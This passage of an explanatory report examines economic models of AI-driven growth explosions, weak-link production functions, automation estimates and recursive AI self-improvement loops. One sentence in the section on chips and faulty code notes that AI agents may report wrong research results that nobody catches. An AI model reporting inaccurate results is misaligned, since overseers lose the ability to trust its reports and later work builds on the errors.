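His forecast has held up better so far. He believed that nothing like the surge of 1913–1972 would happen again in his generation's lifetime or the next. Productivity growth was already picking up as he wrote, but according to his later figures, which Block quotes, TFP growth reached only 1.03% a year in 1994–2004, compared with 1.89% in 1920–1970. It fell to 0.4% in the decade after 2004.

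### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first circulated in 2015 and published in final form in 2021, asked what the statistics should look like if computers were about to cause a growth explosion. Nordhaus dated the singularity to when the economy starts growing by more than 20% a year.

In his model, everything depends on the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, businesses respond to cheaper computers by buying so many more that computers take up a growing share of their costs. Capital then does ever more of the work, including the work of making more capital, and growth rises without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, the share of computers shrinks, and growth falls towards that of the slow inputs. These are the tests and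 results in the revised paper, Nordhaus (2017):

| What should happen before a singularity | What the US data showed | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | about 1, too uncertain to tell | none |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | none |
| Capital's share of income rises | up by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | about 2100, give or take 20 years |
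| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | the ratio fell slowly | none |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | up, but not for computers themselves | more than 100 years away |
| Productivity rises in industries that use computers, even if official figures understate the computers' improvement | no broad rise | none |

A summary of the published version, in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists two further signs. Prices of capital goods should fall quickly, but outside computing they were falling slowly. Wage growth should rise, but it was slowing.

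Newer data do not overturn any of these results. Productivity growth is higher than when Nordhaus wrote, but not above its long-run average. Real hourly pay rose only 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune.

Capital's share has kept rising. The Tribune reports that labour's share of business output was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That leaves 47% for capital, up from at most about 42% in 2015, when Nordhaus's data ended. The rise of about 0.45 percentage points a year almost matches his trend, and at that pace capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, as he forecast. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share is roughly 80%.

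Automation is only one possible cause of the rise. In the second quarter of 2026, by the first official estimate, business prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0% and labour costs per unit of output at 1.3%. That difference alone lowered labour's share by about three-quarters of a percentage point in three months. A jump in prices has little to do with automation.

The tests are better at showing that no explosion had begun than at predicting when one would. The year 2100 deserves little weight because Nordhaus extended recent trends in a straight line, and a singularity is by definition a break with those trends. The elasticity test also depends on his model. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy where runaway growth does not require an elasticity above 1, because accumulating data lets capital take over more and more tasks outright.

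### How a fast sector loses its weight

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s how sectors with slow productivity growth can come to dominate an economy. Suppose 100 workers earn equal wages. Half make electronic devices and half cook restaurant meals, and each worker produces one device or one meal a day. Electronics workers become ten times as productive every decade (26% a year), while cooks' productivity stays the same. After ten years, a device costs a tenth as much as a meal.

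Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. Customers respond to the tenfold fall in relative price by buying only about 3.2 times (10^0.5) as many devices per meal. Now 24 workers make 240 devices a day, and the other 76 cook 76 meals. Wages are the only cost, so electronics' share of spending is also 24%, down from half.

To get the growth of the whole economy, one weights each sector's improvement rate by its share of spending:

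| Year | Electronics' share, elasticity 0.5 | Overall growth | Electronics' share, elasticity 2 | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| 10 | 24% | 6% | 91% | 24% |
| 20 | 9% | 2.4% | 99% | 26% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.8% | 99.9% | 26% |

Electronics improve at the same pace throughout, but with an elasticity of 0.5, the economy nearly stops growing because customers spend almost all their money on meals.

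Nordhaus looked for the Baumol effect in 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as they would with an elasticity below 1. But these shifts slowed overall growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, far too little to explain the slowdown after 1972 by themselves.

Information technology is the obvious real example. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that its share of American value added, the income that an industry's workers and owners earn from production, stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% from 1985 to 2025. Jones remarks that he now carries 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as in the early 1970s. He says the share stayed small because falling prices outweighed the spread of computers.

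Neither half of the example fits this history. With an elasticity of 0.5 and prices falling by 30% a year, computing's share of value added would have shrunk more than a thousandfold in forty years. New uses for computers presumably prevented that, as did programmers' wages, which are part of value added and did not fall. But computing has not come to dominate the economy either. A sector that keeps a 4% share and improves by 25% every year adds one percentage point to annual growth. This can matter a great deal to living standards without making growth accelerate.

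### More researchers for the same growth

Jones also worked with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb on "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper that treats growth as a product of two numbers:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the pay of skilled workers. In the United States this number had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity had fallen. Research productivity, measured as that growth divided by the effective number of researchers, had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 14 years. The paper also found that research productivity had declined in work on crop yields and new medicines. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, the pattern known as Moore's law, took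 more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This counts against Kurzweil's expectation that growing resources would raise the growth rate itself. In chips, growing resources only maintained the existing rate, and in the economy as a whole, the rate fell despite them.

Percentage growth is the right measure for testing acceleration, but a fall in research productivity defined this way does not necessarily mean that researchers have become less inventive. If each researcher adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity falls automatically as technology advances.

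The finding also suggests that new technologies can matter even when the growth rate stays flat. Jones points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1880, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. None of them visibly raised the trend, but growth might have slowed without them.

### Uneven progress as a cause of the slowdown

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson went further in "Bottlenecks" (2023), arguing that uneven progress had itself slowed the economy. An industry often needs several suppliers to improve before it can improve much itself. A maker of delivery drones, for instance, gains little from a better chip if its batteries still run down after twenty minutes.

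"Bottlenecks: Sectoral Imbalances and the US Productivity Slowdown" tests whether uneven technological progress slows growth. It compares industries whose suppliers improved at similar rates with industries whose suppliers improved at very different rates. Where suppliers' progress varied more, the industry's own productivity and patenting grew more slowly. This variation has increased since the 1970s, with electronics improving much faster than other industries. The paper estimates that if the variation had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, productivity in American manufacturing would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007.

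An effect that large is surprising, and the evidence is correlational. Industries with very uneven suppliers may differ in other ways that slow them down. But if even half of the estimated effect is real, lagging technologies pull down the average and also reduce what other industries gain from the fast ones. Progress in a lagging field could then release gains that fast suppliers had already made possible.

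### Free and improved goods

A common reply is that the statistics leave out much of what computers have given people. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said in 2015 that people failed to appreciate what was happening in Silicon Valley because there was no good way to measure it. A free map on a phone adds almost nothing to recorded output and may even reduce it by replacing a printed map.

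Output is surely higher than the official figures show. But a constant error does not affect a comparison between periods. If statisticians had missed one percentage point of growth every year since 1900, growth would still have risen before 1970 and fallen afterwards. The error could explain away the slowdown only if it had grown. Gordon argues that it was probably larger before 1970, when people first got such things as electric light and antibiotics.

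In 2017 Chad Syverson calculated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown in American productivity. Growth in labour productivity had fallen from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2015. Without that fall, output in 2015 would have been higher by about $3 trillion, roughly a sixth of the economy. The largest published estimate he compared this with, of what the internet and related technologies were worth to users beyond what they paid, was about a third of that amount. The slowdown had also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that used or produced more information technology.

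Price collectors may also introduce an error when products disappear. When a new product drives out an old one, they often assume that its price, adjusted for quality, changed as much as the prices of surviving products. This misses the improvement that let the new product replace the old one. Philippe Aghion and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the practice hid about half a percentage point of annual American growth between 1983 and 2013. But the hidden growth did not increase much after 2005, so it cannot explain why measured growth fell by 1.5 points.

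Nordhaus adds that mismeasurement is a smaller problem for goods that businesses buy. If the statistics understate a computer's quality, the company using it will produce more from what looks like the same equipment, and the gain will appear in its measured productivity. In his last test, Nordhaus looked for such gains outside the computer industry. The strongest remaining case for mismeasurement therefore concerns free or improved goods that people use at home. The unmeasured gains would have to be several times larger than current estimates to turn the slowdown into acceleration.

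### What steady growth rules out

Productivity figures are strong evidence against the claim that technology on average has been accelerating over the past fifty years, and they are also evidence against a smooth growth explosion in the near future. On the curves described earlier that reach infinity at a fixed date, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left. If such a curve led to a singularity in 2045, an economy growing by 2% a year in 1995, with fifty years left, would be growing by about 5.3% a year in 2026, with nineteen years left. The American economy is growing far more slowly than that.

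A more distant explosion would barely show in growth statistics. If it were five hundred years away, growth of 2% would rise to only 2.2% in half a century. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) similarly notes that its model is consistent with the steady exponential growth of recent decades.

Past growth rates say even less about a cause that was not yet operating, such as AI systems replacing researchers.

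Such a change would also show up late in national statistics. If a new activity makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, it adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. These amounts are hard to distinguish from ordinary revisions and quarterly swings. In the fifth year it adds 1.6 points, which would be obvious.

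## Growth models in which slow tasks hold back the whole economy

In economists' models of AI, growth can explode without steady progress in every field. But a slow task that is essential and has no substitute limits total output, however fast everything else improves. Economists and their critics disagree mostly about which tasks machines will be able to take over, and how soon.

### The weak-link production function

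Suppose that an economy's output depends on n tasks, such as writing programs, laying bricks and caring for patients. A common formula for combining them is

Y = (α₁·Y₁^ρ + α₂·Y₂^ρ + … + αₙ·Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines carry out. The weight αᵢ reflects how important task i is, and the weights add up to 1. Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution because the elasticity, σ, is the same whatever the amounts of the tasks.

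When σ is below 1, the exponent ρ is negative. If the amount of one task then grows without limit, its term in the sum shrinks to zero and the other terms remain. With σ = 1/2, for example, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + … + αₙ/Yₙ)

which is a weighted harmonic mean, the average that described the two-step job earlier. If a task has a weight of 1/10, total output can never exceed ten times the amount of that task, even if all the others become unlimited.

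The formula also shows how much an unlimited supply of some tasks would be worth. In a competitive market, the share of all spending that goes to task i is αᵢ·(Yᵢ/Y)^ρ. Let s be the combined share of the tasks that become unlimited. Their terms vanish and the sum falls to 1 − s of its former value, so

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ = 1/2 the outer exponent is 1, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

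### What unlimited software would be worth

In his May 2026 talk, Jones applied this reasoning to software. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so an unlimited supply would multiply output by 1/0.98, making the country about 2% richer.

The result depends heavily on σ. The table shows what happens to total output when the amount of a task with a 2% share of spending rises a hundredfold, a millionfold or without limit:

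| Elasticity σ | Hundredfold | Millionfold | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +2% | +2% |
| 1 | +10% | +32% | infinite |
| 2 | +39% | 440-fold | infinite |

At σ = 1 the formula becomes a product, Y = Y₁^α₁ · Y₂^α₂ · … · Yₙ^αₙ, and unlimited output of one task is enough to make total output infinite. But the gains arrive slowly, since a millionfold improvement in that task adds only 32%. When σ is above 1, the economy can do without the slow tasks, and the fast one eventually produces almost everything.

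The 2% share is probably too low. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the draft paper behind the talk, supports it with the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but leaves out the programs that banks and carmakers write for themselves. A share of 4% would double the gain, but the gain would still be small.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only what software does now, and better software would take over work that people do. Jones and Tonetti therefore consider a broader case in which machines supply unlimited amounts of all the work that a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume that this work makes up half of all labour, or a third of GDP. Output then rises by a little under 20% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its original level if it is 0.75.

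In both calculations, the displaced workers stay idle. If half of all workers moved from computer jobs to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output at σ = 0.3 would rise by about 48%. That isn't explosive either, but it is more than twice the gain that Jones and Tonetti report.

Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 for σ, the elasticity between tasks, because economists who estimate the elasticity between capital and labour nearly always get values below 1. One review of many studies arrived at 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates should be higher than the elasticity between tasks, because businesses can respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks as well as by using more machines in the same tasks. Jones and Tonetti add that computers' share of American income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as one would expect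 if σ is below 1. But all this evidence comes from ordinary changes in price. Nobody has observed how businesses respond when a third of all work becomes free, and they would have a strong reason to redesign their products around it.

### When automation produces a singularity

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones used the weak-link formula to study when automation makes growth explode. In their basic model, people do each task until it is automated, and machines do it from then on.

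In the model, two opposing effects can explain why more than a century of automation has not made growth accelerate. Each newly automated task raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. But machine-made goods also become cheaper, and the Baumol effect lowers their share of spending. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income levels off at about a third, even though the fraction of tasks done by people approaches zero.

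Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the curves at the start of the report.

Complete automation of goods production brings Type I. Output is then Y = A·K, where K is the stock of machines and A is their productivity, and it grows at the rate

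growth = g + i·A − δ

Here g is the growth rate of A, i is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. With g at 2%, i at 20%, δ at 5% and A at 0.4, the economy grows by 5% a year. A doubles after 35 years, and the economy then grows by 13% a year. After A doubles again, the economy grows by 29% a year.

Complete automation of research can bring Type II. Machines then produce ideas that raise output, and the extra output pays for more machines. Automating only some research tasks has a much weaker effect when σ is below 1. A single round of automation raises the level of technology but usually not its long-run growth rate, because human researchers soon become the scarce input. If automation continues year after year, the growth rate rises because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

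So with σ below 1, an explosion in these examples requires machines to take over every task. With σ equal to 1, partial automation can be enough. Let a be the automated share of goods production, b the automated share of research, and η the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1%. Let φ measure how much existing ideas help researchers to find new ones. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

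η·b / ((1 − a)·(1 − φ)) > 1

The left side measures the strength of the loop from ideas to output, from output to machines, and from machines back to ideas. If a, b and φ are all 1/2, the condition holds whenever η exceeds 1/2.

But the evidence on falling research productivity suggests that ideas become harder to find, which would make φ negative. Jones and Tonetti take a value of −2 from that evidence. With this value and η = 1, machines would have to do more than three-quarters of the tasks in both goods production and research. The condition is therefore much harder to meet than the example with φ = 1/2 suggests.

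### Inferring past automation from productivity

Jones and Tonetti put numbers on the weak-link model. In their version both people and machines can do any task, though not equally well, and both can improve. A business switches to machines once they are cheaper. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so switching by itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines go on improving faster than people:

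TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline combines human improvement with everything else that raises productivity in all tasks.

To separate these terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast automation had progressed. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks that already existed at the start of the period and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. For American private business, the estimated automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

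When machines take over a task, people can concentrate on the others, which makes labour look more productive even if nobody has become better at anything. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, or about 2.4 percentage points a year. The measured productivity of labour, adjusted for labour's changing share of income, grew by 2.3% a year, so automation accounts for all of it and leaves a baseline of about −0.1% for people's own improvement. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, 1.3 points above that baseline. Since capital's share of income averaged 0.35, machines must have improved faster than people by about 1.3/0.35, or 3.6 points a year with unrounded figures.

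The same calculation gives gaps of 3.2 percentage points in agriculture, 3.8 in software, 5.5 in motor vehicles, 8.5 in retail and 9.5 in computer manufacturing. These gaps are the basis for the paper's main historical finding, that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's.

These figures are lower bounds if businesses tend to start by automating the tasks at which people are least productive. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at tasks people find easy, such as walking over rough ground.

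They also estimated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of private business's TFP growth would have disappeared, because the machines would have been improving at tasks on which people spent a shrinking share of their money. On this account, fast-improving technologies raised overall growth mainly by taking over tasks in areas where productivity was growing slowly.

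The weakness of the calculation is the automation rate, which ChatGPT estimated. If its estimates are twice the true rates, the gap for private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the gap for software becomes negative. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's role the key "weak link" in their results and put the gap at 5 points or more. Machines probably have improved faster than people, but the estimated gap may well change again.

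### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a research sector that improves machines and so leads to more automation. The extra output pays for more research. They run the model twice, once assuming that machines throughout the economy keep the lead over people that they have had in private business as a whole, and once assuming that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

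| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | explosion after about 2100 | infinite income before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls to 0.5% | growth eventually falls to 0.5% |

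In the slower run, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines will eventually do every task makes little difference for about 75 years, because the last few tasks constrain growth only when machines do nearly all the others. Statistics from the coming decades could therefore look the same whether or not growth eventually explodes.

The faster run already looks too fast for the present because it starts around 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the recent growth rate of American output per hour. An economy that joined this path later would also reach the explosion later.

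Jones and Tonetti sum up the feedback in a single number, Φ. It applies to a middle case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at

Φ·n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. The computer industry gives a Φ of about 2. Private business gives 0.95, which implies that growth will very slowly climb to 19% a year.

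That last figure deserves little confidence because it is sensitive to Φ. With Φ at 0.9, long-run growth would be 9%. Halving ChatGPT's automation rate, with the other inputs unchanged, would lower Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3%. The slow start is more robust. The projected gain in 2060 was 19% in the January draft and 13% in the later one, both much smaller than what people usually mean by an explosion.

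### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

The slower run assumes that AI will automate work at the historical pace, which many critics dispute. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them. Their simulation therefore cannot show whether AI resembles earlier automation, only what follows if it does.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the parameters describing research may themselves change, because AI could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better hypotheses. Coey also objects that the model treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up further AI research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, do model separate research sectors, and find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive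 growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

Coey also suggests adding to the model digital workers whose number would grow with investment instead of with the population. This would remove the shortage of labour only in tasks they could do, so the objection still depends on how wide a range of tasks AI will be able to do.

His point about the direction of research is harder to answer. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines in all tasks at the same percentage rate, but in reality companies have most to gain from improving the slowest task. If output is the harmonic mean of two tasks, one at a level of 100 and the other at 1, doubling the fast one raises output by 0.5%, while doubling the slow one raises it by 98%.

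*Data-Driven Automation* models machines that improve at a task as they accumulate data on it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, businesses direct more capital to the tasks with little data, and machines keep taking over more of them. When tasks are very easy to substitute, capital may concentrate in the few that machines already do well, and automation can stall there. A low elasticity of substitution thus makes slow tasks more harmful but also more profitable to automate.

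However, this incentive is not new. Inventors have known for decades that many households would pay well for a machine that folds laundry. The historical data already include the results of such efforts, so the forecast would change only if inventors became better at responding to the incentive. AI may make them better at this, but Coey offers no estimate and admits that suggesting extensions is easier than building them.

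He also objects that the model assigns each task entirely to people or entirely to machines. An electrician who consults an AI system while rewiring a house still does the job, but may do it faster. AI could therefore raise human productivity in slow tasks before anyone automates them. Jones and Tonetti can reply that looking up a wiring diagram is a separate task, which machines have taken over, and that the electrician's work with pliers and cable remains as slow as before.

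A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but disputes the dates. It gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040, which matches the highest figure on the growth chart in Jones's talk. The blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. He also thinks σ "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour.

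The forecast about robots matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. The post extends the pattern in METR's time horizons and similar benchmarks from cognitive tasks to physical ones. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, and household robots such as NEO still depended on remote operators in late 2026. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since the 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Still, the post is right that a model fitted to earlier machines could miss the arrival of general-purpose ones.

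The claim about σ is too strong. Even if machines did everything, some of them could improve much more slowly than others, and σ would determine how far the slow ones held back the rest. The post itself predicts limits resembling energy shortages after 2030, in which case energy would be the weak link and the same formula would apply to it.

Other critics doubt that σ will stay so low. People can change what they buy when something becomes very cheap, as they do when a video call replaces a flight. If customers switch easily from a product that contains essential slow tasks to a rival that contains none, the economy can grow without speeding up those tasks. Aggregate spending figures so far suggest that σ is low, but they are averages, and a few new products with high elasticities could eventually matter more.

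In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the wider debate over whether AI could raise economic growth about tenfold. They examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can substitute broadly for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because of physical bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's slower run, the condition of broad substitution is not met for most of the century.

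Total output may not be the right thing to watch. Coey (2025) argued that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly improve living standards while aggregate growth stagnated. Even without a growth explosion, people might regard that as a technological singularity in Vinge's sense, since they could hardly foresee life afterwards.

### Physical bottlenecks that might last

The strongest case against an explosion would be an essential physical task that machines can never do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) formalizes this idea, building on work by the economist Pascual Restrepo. A task is a bottleneck if total output can grow without limit only when either the amount of the task or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit.

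In the paper's model, if computing power has an upper limit, people may keep some physical tasks simply because automating them would use a lot of computing power that is worth more elsewhere. If computing power grows without limit, people keep physical tasks only if at least one essential physical bottleneck can't be automated with any amount of computing.

That is a strong assumption, and the paper doesn't prove it. Human bodies already do these tasks with modest amounts of energy, so no law of physics prevents a machine from doing them. An infinite cost is more plausible where customers insist that a person do the work.

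Jones and Tonetti list five tasks that they expect people to keep for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. A task is a permanent weak link only if machines can never do it and the economy can never do without it. Rewiring probably fails the first condition, because a sufficiently skilful robot could do it. Professional sport may meet the first but surely fails the second, since factories and laboratories could keep expanding without it. Care for dementia patients comes closest to meeting both, if families refuse to leave it to machines. Even then, scarce care would limit the economy only to the extent that people could not substitute other things for it.

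Some slow inputs do not involve human labour. Factories need energy, land and minerals, and a trial that measures a drug's effects over five years cannot finish sooner. Automation alone does not remove these constraints. Engineers have to use less of the scarce input or find a substitute. Such inputs may be more likely than any human skill to remain bottlenecks.

### The condition for a growth explosion

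With σ below 1, output can grow without limit only if the effective amount of every essential task does too. A task can stop limiting output if people keep getting better at it through better tools or methods, if machines that keep improving take it over, or if someone finds a substitute, so that the task is no longer essential.

This is weaker than requiring steady progress everywhere. A task may go unimproved for a century before machines take it over within a few years. It may also never improve, if the economy stops needing it. But a single essential task that never improves caps output. When σ is 1 or higher, there is no such cap, although growth still explodes only if the feedback from output to ideas is strong enough.

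The condition also applies only to endless growth. Permanent weak links do not rule out a period of growth above 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity. Jones writes that acceleration requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, so a few could remain. Suppose that people must always do 3% of tasks, as in one case from Jones and Tonetti, and that machines become unlimitedly productive at the rest. If people moved into those last tasks but became no better at them, the model's formulas imply a ceiling on income of nearly 18 times its 2023 level. An economy growing by 20% a year would reach that ceiling in about 16 years.

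## Whether AI research can accelerate while other fields lag

The narrowest claim of acceleration concerns only AI research, so it could be true even if no other technology sped up. Taylor rejected most of Kurzweil's case but made an exception for AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems add to the effective number of researchers as they get better at AI research, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems.

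Feedback loops like this are common and rarely cause runaway growth. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so the loop accelerates AI progress only if each improvement helps the next round of research more than the growing difficulty hinders it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if it would happen even with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. AI may also progress faster simply because companies spend more on it, which would not show that the loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration on its own.

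A lagging technology can hold back this loop only if AI research needs it and has no substitute for it. A slow field that doesn't meet both conditions is not evidence against the claim, however many people use its products.

### Kitchens, chips and faulty code

AI research does not depend on progress in kitchen appliances. Dishwashers that unloaded themselves would give researchers a little more free time, but their experiments don't require them.

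Chips are a harder case. AI companies use them to train models, to run experiments and to run the AI systems that help with research. Better algorithms get more out of the chips a company already has, so they can partly replace new chips. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. They illustrate an extreme version of this with the formula

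C = min(A, T) · T

where C is the capability of an AI model, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising A further does nothing. In that case, slow chip production would eventually stop the loop.

The loop could also include the chip industry. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain acceleration, 65% for a loop through chip technology and 80% for one through chip production. These figures are subjective estimates. A loop that needs new factories would probably be much slower than one that uses existing chips.

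Unreliable software may pass the test too, but for a different reason than Lanier gave. When an experiment crashes, researchers can fix the program and run it again. An unnoticed error that makes a bad training method look good does more damage, because later work builds on it. So AI research depends less on how often programs crash than on how often AI agents report wrong results that nobody catches.

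A lagging part of AI software can also limit AI progress. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI research accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI systems can also improve the other process.

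### Research fields that help one another

AI research may accelerate with help from neighbouring fields even if it could not do so alone. Davidson and his co-authors model an economy with several research sectors, such as AI algorithms and computing hardware, in which progress in one helps research in another. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary of the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more computing power and more research.

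Two sectors are enough to show how their condition for explosive growth works. When a sector's own technology improves by 1%, let the amount of progress it makes per year rise by a% in one sector and d% in the other. Let b and c be the corresponding effects of each sector's technology on the other sector's progress. The combined strength of the loops is then

λ = (a + d)/2 + √( ((a − d)/2)² + b·c )

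and growth accelerates if λ is above 1. (In the general case, λ is the largest eigenvalue of a table of all such effects.)

If a and d are both 0.5 and the sectors don't affect each other, λ is 0.5 and progress slows down in both. If the sectors do affect each other, with b and c both 0.6, λ rises to 1.1 and progress accelerates in both, though neither would accelerate alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result for organisations. If they share their improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is.

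In the formula, another field affects whether AI research accelerates only if b and c are both nonzero. If AI helps engineers design better ovens but better ovens do nothing for AI, either b or c is zero. Their product is then zero, so AI research accelerates or slows down exactly as it would without ovens.

Davidson and colleagues quantify their condition using only labour's share of income, the rate at which research gets harder in each sector and the share of tasks that machines take over. They find that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. Automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware research than in other research.

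The 13% threshold, which sounds very low, depends on setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks to exactly 1, the lowest value at which slow tasks don't cap output. If the automated tasks start with a 13% share of output, 1% more AI labour initially adds 0.13% to output at any elasticity. After AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1% still adds 0.13% if the elasticity is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, it adds only about 0.015%, so a feedback loop that relies on this effect soon weakens.

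Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider such bottlenecks an important feature of AI economics. Growth can explode in their model even with these bottlenecks, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, so automating a fixed 13% of tasks is not enough.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. This result needs caution because the simulation leaves out bottlenecks. They also note that an economy only just past the threshold for explosive growth might take many decades to explode. Their coauthor Anton Korinek now heads a group at Anthropic that studies the economics of AI, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.

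### More tasks and cheaper AI labour

How fast AI takes over new tasks is central to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI. Tadepalli models AI research with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers. Software can improve in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and in *efficiency*, the amount of work a chip delivers on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as efficiency because Tadepalli treats higher quality and lower cost as interchangeable.

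Progress in either one soon stalls without the other. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the number of researchers whose work the AI systems could match, α the share of tasks that AI can do and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Total research capacity R then obeys two limits:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to match another 100. If its AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, research capacity can never exceed that of 200 people, because the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. If the AI's efficiency instead grows without limit but it can do only half the tasks, people have to do the other half. Research capacity then stops at about 590 researchers, using Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61.

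For the loop to sustain itself, both limits have to rise faster than research gets harder. Tadepalli expresses this as two returns, each of which must be above 1. The return on efficiency is

efficiency growth / growth in research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

with both rates expressed as yearly exponents. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has thus made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling the loop needs.

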